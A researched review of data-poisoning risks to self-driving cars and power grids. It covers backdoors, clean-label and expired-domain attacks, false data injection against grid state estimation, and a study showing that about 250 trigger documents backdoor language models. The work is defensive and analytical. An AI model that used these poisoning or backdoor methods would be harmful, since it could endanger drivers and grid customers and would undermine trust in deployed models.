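# Data poisoning in self-driving cars and power grid control: the risks and how feasible the attacks are

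## How data poisoning works, and what learned models do in cars and power grids

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model misbehave. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words common in legitimate mail, which made it reject legitimate mail. In 2017 another group published BadNets, an attack that left an image classifier working normally except on images containing a small patch.

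Data poisoning is a concern in cars and power grids because learned models do, or may come to do, work there that can have physical consequences if it goes wrong. A self-driving car uses these models to find stop signs in camera images. Grid engineers use them, or propose using them, to predict electricity demand and to check whether the network could withstand a failure. However, a good deal of other equipment stands between a model's error and any harm.

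### Training, and what corrupted examples do to it

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. One example might be a photograph labeled "stop sign"; another might be a day's weather and date, labeled with the amount of electricity customers used. A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and training searches for the parameters that make the total loss as low as possible. This search does not distinguish true examples from false ones.

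Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, set the problem out as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker, who may know the clean data and the training method, adds false examples, and the defender trains on everything. If the defender filters nothing out, the training amounts to

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

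Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, $\theta$ is all the parameters together, and $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ is the loss on one example. $D_c$ is the clean set, with $n$ examples, and $D_p$ is the poisoned set. "Arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the bracket smallest. That value, $\hat{\theta}$, is the model the defender ends up with. Steinhardt and colleagues fix the size of $D_p$ at $\epsilon n$, so $\epsilon=0.03$ means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. The poisoning rate, the share of all training examples that the attacker has altered or added, is then 3 in 103, or 2.9%. Their attacker can only add examples. NIST's definition also covers an attacker who modifies existing examples, which moves them from the first sum to the second.

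Data poisoning is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter. Suppose an engineer wants one number for typical demand at six in the evening and picks the one with the smallest total squared error, which is the average. With 95 true readings of 1,000 megawatts and five false readings of 600, the estimate falls from 1,000 to 980. The shift is proportional to the number of false readings and their distance from the true value. A neural network has millions of parameters, so false examples can change its answers in one region of inputs and barely affect the rest.

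Choosing the false examples well is an optimisation problem with two levels. On the inner level, the victim trains on clean and poisoned data together. On the outer level, the attacker adjusts the poisoned data $D_p$ to make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on chosen inputs, then lets the inner training run again. Repeating this for a large network takes a lot of computation. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that approximate the outer step without solving the inner one.

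The effect of the false examples depends heavily on the data. With 3% poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23%. On a handwritten-digit task, however, an idealised outlier filter held the error to 4% at most, even with 30% poisoned data. The effect also depends on how the victim trains the model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many published attacks weaken when the victim's network design, training algorithm or method of varying the training images differs from that in the original experiment.

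### General damage, backdoors and clean labels

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates dogs from parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on some training pictures, which shifts the boundary between the two classes out of place. Label flipping requires little knowledge of the model, but the attacker may have to alter a large share of the training set, and the damage tends to show in the accuracy figures that developers check before release. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's answers only on a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance.

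A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a mark on a sign or a particular manoeuvre by another vehicle. The two sums in the formula show why a backdoor can stay hidden. When an attacker only flips labels, clean and poisoned examples give different labels to similar inputs, so the model fits both less well. A backdoor creates little such conflict because clean examples do not contain the trigger. The model can fit all the clean examples and also learn to classify a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign. Its error on ordinary test images stays low, so a developer who checks only that figure will not notice the backdoor.

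This concealment requires the attacker to control the data that the model receives in use as well as the training data. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both. For a car, someone has to put the mark on the sign or drive the manoeuvre. An attacker who controls the training code or the model itself can also insert a backdoor directly, without touching the training data. Developers who adapt a pre-trained model, one that somebody else has trained, to a new task may inherit such a backdoor, and researchers have designed some to survive the adaptation.

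Mislabelled pictures are easy for a person to spot. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem because every corrupted example still has a correct label. The attacker instead alters the picture slightly, so that a human annotator still sees a stop sign but the features the network extracts resemble those of another object or include the trigger. NIST considers this the more realistic threat, since outsiders can often supply data without controlling the labels, and adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* points out, however, that existing work often allows changes so large that the images are visibly corrupted.

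A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will use over the coming hours or days. The label is the demand that meters later record, so altering a label means falsifying the meter archive. The nearest equivalent of a clean-label attack would leave the demand figures alone and tamper with an input, such as the weather record.

### Poisoning, test-time attacks and false data injection

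A test-time attack, often called evasion in the literature, changes the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, describe it as a search for the smallest change $r$ to an input $x$ such that $f(x+r)\neq f(x)$, where $f$ is the trained model. The attack leaves the parameters of $f$ unchanged, whereas poisoning changes them.

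The most famous attack on road signs happens at test time. Researchers stuck black and white stickers on signs, and a classifier misread them, although nobody had touched its training data. This attack is easily confused with poisoning because a backdoor trigger can also be a sticker. But a backdoor trigger works because corrupted training taught the model to respond to it, so its design can be more or less arbitrary, and a cleanly trained model would normally still read the sign correctly. A test-time sticker has to exploit a weakness that the model already has. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor but leaves this ordinary weakness in place.

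False data injection belongs to power grids and, in its original form, involves no learned model at all. Control rooms cannot measure everything, and meters err, so they rely on state estimation: the calculation by which a control room infers voltages and flows across the grid from imperfect measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard linear version. If $z$ is the list of meter readings, $\hat{x}$ the estimated state of the grid and $H$ a matrix that encodes the network's equations, then $H\hat{x}$ gives the readings that the meters ought to show. The software computes the residual

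$$\lVert z-H\hat{x}\rVert$$

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A single broken meter disagrees with its neighbours and produces a large residual. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the current layout of the network can forge several readings that agree with one another. The residual stays small, the alarm stays silent, and the estimate is wrong.

Liu and colleagues used a simplified, linear model of power flow. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends their result to the full alternating-current equations. It shows that forged readings consistent with the physics can pass a residual check even if the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the system. Such an attack is still hard in practice. The grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and utilities keep information about it in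 guarded control centres. Many of the meters are in protected substations. Liu and colleagues also thought that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the harm would depend on what the control room did with the false estimate.

The two attacks overlap when a utility stores its live measurements and later trains a model on them, because forged readings then become poisoned training data. NIST describes a similar case. Some industrial plants use learned detectors to watch for intrusions into their operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers often retrain these detectors on fresh plant data because the normal signals drift over time. During retraining, an intruder can feed in readings that resemble those of the planned attack, so that the detector raises no alarm when the attack comes.

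### From sensors to steering in a driving system

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how a driving system senses its surroundings. Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collect data. Software then filters, synchronises and calibrates the data and, in many systems, combines the data from different sensors. In the perception stage, learned models and hand-written rules detect objects, assign them to classes such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and track them from frame to frame.

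*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that lead to a self-driving car's movements. Localisation finds the car's position on a digital map, which may already contain the signs, traffic lights and lanes. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning uses the car's position, the traffic rules, the state of the signals and the predicted movements to choose a path and a target speed. Control converts these into commands for steering, acceleration and braking. According to the paper, AI plays a predominant role in localisation, perception (which there includes prediction), planning and the interface with people. It plays a somewhat smaller role in control and only an incidental one in system management, which handles faults and logs data.

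An attacker can therefore target several learned components, each trained on a different kind of example. Sign recognition learns from labelled images. Prediction learns from recorded paths of vehicles and pedestrians, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* mentions an attack that altered such paths so that a driving system misinterpreted how vehicles moved. A planner that imitates human drivers learns from driving logs. End-to-end designs partly merge these stages, and a single network may turn sensor data into a planned path. Such a system may have no separate "stop sign" output for an engineer to inspect. Fernández Llorca and colleagues described end-to-end learning as becoming predominant in planning.

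### Attack success rates and crashes

Researchers usually summarise a backdoor experiment by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If a classifier reads 95 out of 100 marked stop signs as speed limit signs, the rate is 95%. For a marked sign to cause a collision, much more has to happen. One way to write the chance is

$$P(\text{crash})=P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{misread}\mid\text{seen})\times P(\text{unsafe move}\mid\text{misread})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{unsafe move})$$

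where the vertical bar means "given that". A success rate on a set of images estimates the second factor alone, and only for the distances, angles and lighting that the set happens to include.

Even that factor does not apply directly to the road, because a camera takes many pictures as the car approaches. Suppose the planner acts on a reading only if it persists for ten frames, and the model has a 90% chance of misreading each frame. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. But successive frames look much alike, so the errors are not independent, and from the image test alone, the true figure could be anywhere between zero and 90%, depending on how the errors cluster.

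The third factor depends on the map, the other sensors, the planner's rules and the driver, if there is one. On the industry's scale of automation, a person drives or supervises at levels 1 and 2 and stands by to take over at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, there may be no driver. The fourth factor depends on traffic, since running a stop sign at an empty junction doesn't cause a collision.

An attack with a modest success rate can still be dangerous, because one error at a bad moment may be enough to cause harm. Errors can also compound. A car that drifts sideways gets an unfamiliar view of the road, which may cause the model to err again. Only a closed-loop test, on a track or in simulation, can reveal this, because the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes its next input.

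### Measurement, dispatch and protection in a grid

A grid has to match supply and demand continuously, within the limits of its lines and transformers. The control room first collects measurements from substations, and state estimation turns them into a consistent picture of voltages and flows. In the scheme Kundur presents to students in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, the next step is contingency analysis, which also uses the load forecast. The software simulates the failure of one component after another and checks whether the rest of the grid would cope.

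That check is based on the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component, such as a large generator or a transmission line. When a line fails, its power immediately shifts onto other lines, which may overload and disconnect too. A grid can be working normally and still be insecure, because the next failure would push it past a limit. Operators respond by changing the flows before a failure occurs.

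Dispatch, the setting of each generator's output, commonly relies on optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest outputs within the grid's physical limits. A security-constrained version also allows for possible failures. Operators hold back some capacity as operating reserve to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. In a hypothetical grid with 800 megawatts of reserve, the largest generator produces 700 megawatts. If the demand forecast is 600 megawatts too low, the reserve covers the gap and customers notice nothing. But only 200 megawatts of reserve remain, so losing the largest generator before operators bring in more supply would leave the grid 500 megawatts short.

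The faster layers of grid control work without waiting for a person. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008), from the body that sets those standards for North America, defines automatic generation control as equipment that adjusts generation across an area from a central location. It typically acts every few seconds. Protective relays in substations are faster still. They measure local currents and voltages and open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault. Conventional relays follow settings calculated by engineers, so they have no training data to poison.

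Researchers have proposed learned models for nearly all of these functions, as the review by Zhang and colleagues documents. Operators do not necessarily use these models. The right-hand column shows what an error would change first.

| Function | Learned model that researchers have proposed | What an error would change first |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of demand, wind and sun | Recurrent neural networks, which suit data in time order | The generation and reserve that operators schedule |
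| State estimation | Neural networks with grid physics built in | The operators' picture of the grid |
| Security assessment | Decision trees that replace slow simulations | Warnings that the next failure would be dangerous |
| Optimal power flow | Neural networks that approximate the full calculation | The outputs that generators receive as targets |
| Emergency control | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Which customers lose supply to save the rest |
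| Finding faults | Image-style networks applied to distribution lines | Where the utility looks for the fault |

Attacks on grid models face constraints that attacks on image classifiers do not. Physical laws tie power readings together, so a lone false value may stand out against its neighbours, whereas an attacker can change one pixel in an image without affecting the others. Zhang and colleagues also class an attack on a grid model as ineffective unless it affects the grid's operation or control, even if it fools the model. Similarly, a self-driving car can misread an image without crashing.

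## Three views of how serious the danger is

Most specialists accept that corrupted training data can change what a model does, but they disagree about whether anyone is likely to use it against a car or a power grid, and about how much harm would follow. Some think poisoning is a practical threat that engineers have neglected. Others think it is mostly a laboratory concern, because real attackers have easier methods. A third view, suggested by recent advice from government cyber security agencies, is that the danger depends mainly on how much a model can do without a person's approval.

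### Poisoning as a neglected threat

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) make this case for power grids in *Data Poisoning*. The group, from the University of Texas at Austin and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reviewed published attacks on learned grid models and concluded that researchers have studied test-time attacks much more than poisoning. They attribute this to an assumption that training is secure, which would leave only the finished model's inputs open to attack.

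In their account, two trends weaken that assumption. Renewable energy and extreme weather make the grid more variable, so its models need fast and frequent updates, each of which is another chance for bad data to get in. Training is also increasingly distributed among several parties. In federated learning, they train one shared model, but each keeps its own data and sends only parameter updates to a central server. This suits load forecasting because customers are reluctant to share consumption records. A single corrupted participant has less influence on the shared model, but an attacker has more participants to choose from.

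The poisoning studies in the review cover forecasts, prices and the software that protects the grid. Liang and colleagues altered past demand, past temperatures or both, and each attack worsened a load forecast even with detectors in place. Gunn and colleagues poisoned a reinforcement-learning agent that set electricity prices, and found that such attacks could stall its learning, make it lose money or raise peak demand. Other groups defeated detectors of electricity theft and the checks that catch bad measurements.

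This evidence has gaps. The review discusses nine grid studies of test-time attacks and eight of poisoning but does not count studies systematically, so the size of the imbalance rests on the authors' judgement. The studies also examine how corrupted data affects a model once it is in the training set, not whether an outsider could put it there. Agah and colleagues planned to study the effects of poisoning next by carrying out their own attacks on learned models for grid optimisation.

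Another argument for worry is that a poisoned model's errors can spread widely. In a test-time attack, the attacker has to alter each input they want the model to get wrong, and the errors stop when the tampering stops. Poisoning leaves the model with what Agah and colleagues call "a known bias that can be exploited", and every copy of the model has it.

If a company sends the same sign-recognition model to 50,000 cars, a corrupted model reaches the whole fleet in one software update and stays there until the company replaces it, whereas a misleading sticker affects only the cars that pass it. Even retraining will not help if the false examples are still in the training archive. Similarly, a vendor that sells one forecasting model to several utilities could pass the same error to all their control rooms. A backdoor has less of this advantage, because someone still has to display the trigger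 wherever they want an error.

An attacker may not need much data, either: researchers have planted a backdoor in language models of several sizes with about 250 documents.

Confirmed cases of poisoning are rare, but victims may not notice it. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that they feared poisoning more than any other attack, but that their security engineers mostly had no way to detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), another interview study, found that most participants did not understand the subject well enough to secure the models they used. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), attacks on machine-learning systems happen far more often than many practitioners realise. That claim covers every kind of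 attack, so it does not show that poisoning is common.

### A danger mostly confined to the laboratory

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out the sceptical case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Several of them worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which measure how a model's loss changes when each part of its input changes slightly. An attacker who can compute gradients knows which small changes will do the most damage. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that criminals also use gradients.

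The researchers began with the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of them went through about 4,600 of the flagged inputs to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The makers of these pages had blurred, cropped or stretched company logos, restyled the company's name or left it out. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades.

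This is not proof, because a web page does not show how its maker designed it. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still repeats the finding as a reason to doubt that gradient-based attacks are practical in that field.

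Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers should attack whole systems rather than models alone, because in practice a model is one part of a larger system and an attacker has to get past all of it. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's. Only the fourth examines the content itself, with the kind of deep-learning classifier that academics usually attack. Cars and grids have layers too, such as maps and other sensors in cars, and reserves and protective relays in grids.

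Having several layers does not make a system safe, as the phishing pages showed. An attacker also does not always need to fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment by Nassi and colleagues in which real cars stopped for "phantom" human figures that had no depth. The system worked as its developers intended, because they had tuned it to prioritize human silhouettes.

Cost is central to the sceptical case. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a defender first roughly estimate how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely benefit with the attacker's cost. The defender then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk, and decides whether the risk justifies paying for a countermeasure. Researchers seldom make such estimates. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27%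 did not mention cost, and only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

Even papers that measure the resources an attack requires tend to leave out human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two needed only 320 queries to the detectors but took all 42 days. A single contestant finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The usual measure is the number of queries, which makes the winners' attack look easier even though it took more people and more time.

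All of these case studies concern test-time attacks, so they bear on poisoning only indirectly, but the reasoning about how much effort an attack takes carries over more easily. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real attacker would poison a dataset only as a means to some other end, and would choose an easier method if there were one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies a similar test to cases from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of these cases, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 relied on intrusion and malicious software, not corrupted training data.

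This reasoning applies less well to a hostile state. Phishers attack every day for profit and drop a method that costs too much, whereas a government that wants one blackout at a chosen moment may accept years of preparation. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out powerful attackers in future, and they think it proper to study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating such attackers as typical.

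Surveys of practitioners give more direct evidence on poisoning. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people, most of them in industry. About 17% had seen someone circumvent their AI systems, but only five of the incidents they described were attacks on machine learning, and only two of those were poisoning. One respondent wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described employees at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Two more respondents described image-recognition errors that had led to dangerous path planning in self-driving vehicles, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

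The sabotage supports both sides. As the sceptics would expect, the employees did not need gradients or any knowledge of the model. But they did corrupt the training data, and their legitimate access to it matters because the most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning, in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach their data. Another eight doubted that any attacker would bother.

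In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could access. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives, and only 4.7% reported that outsiders had both. Access to a car's inputs is easier to get than these figures suggest, because anyone can put a mark on a roadside sign.

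Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the published literature. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, researchers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners drew that share of their data from public sources. Most used little or no public data, or a great deal of it. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers overestimate what attackers can do.

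They also concluded that the conditions for every attack they examined, including poisoning and backdoors, do occur in practice. Among companies that kept their final training set closed, 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it earlier. Of all respondents, 48.1% adapted pre-trained models from third parties, and an attacker can put a backdoor in such a model without access to the company's own data. The survey therefore gives more reason to doubt the typical experiment than to doubt the danger of poisoning. It also provides little evidence about cars and grids, since only 9.2% of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers and the sectors it lists do not include electricity.

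### Danger in proportion to authority

Both arguments so far concern the attacker, but another approach is to look at the model's position in the plant or vehicle and work out what would happen if its output were wrong for any reason. The clearest example is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, including the NSA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany and the UK. It is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure and does not cover cars.

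CISA treats data poisoning as one risk among many and gives no estimate of its likelihood. In its guidance, it advises operators to protect their data against intentional and accidental poisoning, and to know where training data is stored and who can change it, including any vendor with remote or cloud access. It also advises them to add data poisoning to the list of attacks they plan for and to monitor models in use for signs of manipulation.

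CISA's advice becomes stricter as the model gains control over equipment. When a model only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the operator's existing procedure for approving changes. It urges caution with "active" systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. It advises operators to limit active control unless a person can approve or stop what the model does. If a model changes the control logic itself, CISA recommends adding safety thresholds, comparing the model's output with other sensors, or creating points where a person can intervene.

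CISA gives a fictional example of a model that predicts when an industrial generator will need maintenance. The main risk it lists from a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early. In CISA's accompanying advice on monitoring, such a model can read plant data but cannot send commands. If an attacker poisoned it, the company might waste money or miss a fault that ordinary inspection would then have to catch. If the model could also shut the generator down, the same corrupted data could cause a shutdown without further action by the attacker.

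The guidance also recommends that operators set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and that their emergency plans cover how to bypass or replace the model. This fallback protects against a poisoned model as well as an ordinary faulty one, but only if a person or monitoring system recognises the failure, which is harder with a backdoor.

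CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Its reason is that they can invent plausible but false information, not that they could be poisoned. The agencies say language models are used mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models are closer to the machinery. Some modern industrial controllers run them for tasks such as load balancing, and vendors are building devices that include models for predicting changes in grid frequency. An operator could therefore give a model authority without fully realizing it, so CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off.

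CISA acknowledges that human oversight also has limits. People who rely on a model may lose the skill to run the plant without it, or overlook a danger because the model missed it. False alarms can distract them. The agencies recommend training staff to check a model against independent evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

A larger difficulty is that a model can have more influence than its formal authority suggests. A load forecast does not directly control any equipment, but if operators use it every day to schedule generation and reserve, a false forecast can affect the whole grid through decisions that people have approved. Those people may have no second forecast to compare it with. The distinction between active and passive models works only if the person in the loop has an independent way to tell that the model is wrong.

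The same reasoning suggests more concern about cars, because their perception and planning models act within fractions of a second, and a supervising driver, if there is one, may have little time to correct them. How much control one corrupted model has depends on what else in the car can override it, such as a map that already contains the stop sign.

### The disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact, and someone could agree with the sceptics on some of them but not others.

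1. Can an attacker get corrupted data into training? Agah and colleagues think researchers have wrongly assumed that training is secure, while most of Grosse and colleagues' respondents reported that outsiders could not reach their data. The answer depends on the less direct routes, such as public datasets, labelling staff and pre-trained models, and on how little data an attack needs.

2. How strongly would that data affect the model? Published attacks often involve large poisoning rates and standard benchmarks. Tests with small amounts of poison, on models that developers have trained and filtered in their usual way, would be more informative.

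3. Would the model's error cause physical harm? This is where a model's authority matters most. Closed-loop tests could answer it for cars. For grids, it would take simulations that include reserves, protective relays and operators' responses.

4. Would an attacker choose poisoning over the alternatives? The sceptics expect attackers to take the cheapest route, and past incidents are the best available evidence of what they do. But an attacker who wants to affect a whole fleet at once, or to stay hidden for months, may value things that cheaper methods do not offer.

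5. Would anyone detect the corruption in time? If developers usually catch poisoned models before release, the small number of known cases is reassuring. If they rarely look, or their tests cannot reveal a backdoor, it means much less.

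## Can an attacker get corrupted data into training?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that hundreds of papers had studied what corrupted training examples could do, but had largely ignored how an attacker would get them into the training set. The attacker's route depends on who controls the data, and a model for a car or a power grid may use data from several owners.

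| Source | Who controls it | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The maintainers, and the owners of the websites they draw on | Control of some of those websites |
| Labels | Contractors and their staff | A job with a contractor, or a hold over someone who has one |
| Recordings from vehicle fleets | The company, which chooses what to keep | Something staged on a road where the fleet drives |
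| Pre-trained models | The supplier, and the site that hosts the files | A model that developers choose to adopt |
| Weather records and meter readings | Weather services, utilities and, to some extent, customers | Access to many meters, or to the archive |
| Training shared among many parties | Each participant, for its own data | Control of enough participants |
| The developer's own systems | Employees who may change data or code | Such a job, or a stolen account |

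### Public datasets

Some public datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright problems, to distribute as a single file. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption for the image at that address. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the listed addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

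Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. Their own server corrupted none of them, because it answered each image request with a "not found" error.

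Researchers measured the possible damage on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the attack made the model assign a particular image to a class they had chosen. They had picked the 1,000 images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after someone corrected the live page.

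Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended check, which compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no such fingerprints.

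These datasets consist of ordinary web images and text, not driving logs or meter readings. They would affect a car mainly if its developer started from a general image model trained on them. It is harder to see how they would affect a load forecast.

### How few examples are enough

The feasibility of every route depends on how many poisoned examples an attack needs, because getting a few hundred into a dataset is much easier than getting in a few million. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured that number for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,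 each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

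Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, not on the rate. When they fine-tuned a finished model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

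Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed percentage of the data. If that were true, larger datasets would be safer. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 false documents in a collection of a million, but a million in a collection of a billion. If 250 false documents are enough in both cases, the larger collection is easier to poison, because it draws on more sources and the attacker may need access to only one of them.

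Clean documents may do little to dilute a backdoor, since they do not contain the trigger, whereas true readings do dilute false ones in an average. But when Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text alone, the German backdoor gradually weakened.

The figure of 250 may not apply to driving or grid models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers give a language model before release. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers stressed that the harmless behaviour they tested was unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most advanced models.

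Anyone can publish a web page that a language-model developer may later collect, but a carmaker's sensor archive isn't as open to the public. The LAION-400M test suggests that a small number of examples can be enough to poison an image model, but it changed the model's answer about one particular image. A backdoor on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles, which may take more examples.

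A load forecast differs even more. Ten years of hourly demand is only 87,600 readings, so 250 false ones would be about 0.3% of the data, a share roughly 1,800 times larger than in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If an attacker wants to lower the forecast in general, without a trigger, the accurate readings also dilute the effect of the false ones, as they would in an average. The experiment shows that a low poisoning rate doesn't guarantee safety, but a utility can't use it to determine how many false readings its own model could tolerate.

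### Backdoors in pre-trained models

An attacker can plant a backdoor by supplying a pre-trained model, without access to the developer's data. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed this with traffic signs in *Regula Sub-rosa*. They put a backdoor in a model that recognised German signs, then used that model as the starting point for one that recognised US signs. The backdoor's target was the US stop sign, which the first model had no category for. The second model was trained on clean data, but it still classified every test image containing the trigger as a stop sign.

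The attack exploits a common way of adapting models. A developer keeps the early layers of the network, which turn an image into a set of features, and trains only the last layers on new data. If $g$ stands for the early layers and $h$ for the retrained ones, the adapted model computes $h(g(x))$ for an image $x$. Yao and colleagues altered $g$ so that

$$g(x_{\text{triggered}})\approx g(x_{\text{stop}})$$

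where $x_{\text{triggered}}$ is an image of any sign with the trigger added and $x_{\text{stop}}$ is an image of a stop sign. The later layers receive only the features, so they give both images much the same answer. Clean training data doesn't remove the backdoor, because it changes only $h$. In fact, training $h$ to recognise stop signs is what activates it.

The backdoor did not reduce accuracy on normal images. The US model classified 85.6% of them correctly, compared with 84.7% for a model that started from a clean German one. Yao and colleagues also tested a more realistic version, in which they represented the stop sign with a few smartphone photographs taken on the street, and the attack still succeeded every time. With a single photograph, it succeeded 67% of the time on average.

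However, the trigger was a patch in a fixed corner of each image, not a mark on the sign, so the test does not show whether a camera on a moving car would detect it. The attack's success also depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. In a similar test with faces, retraining any layer before the one that held the backdoor cut the success rate to zero. Retraining more layers also made the face model less accurate, which may deter developers with little data of their own, but a carmaker with millions of labelled images has less reason to avoid it.

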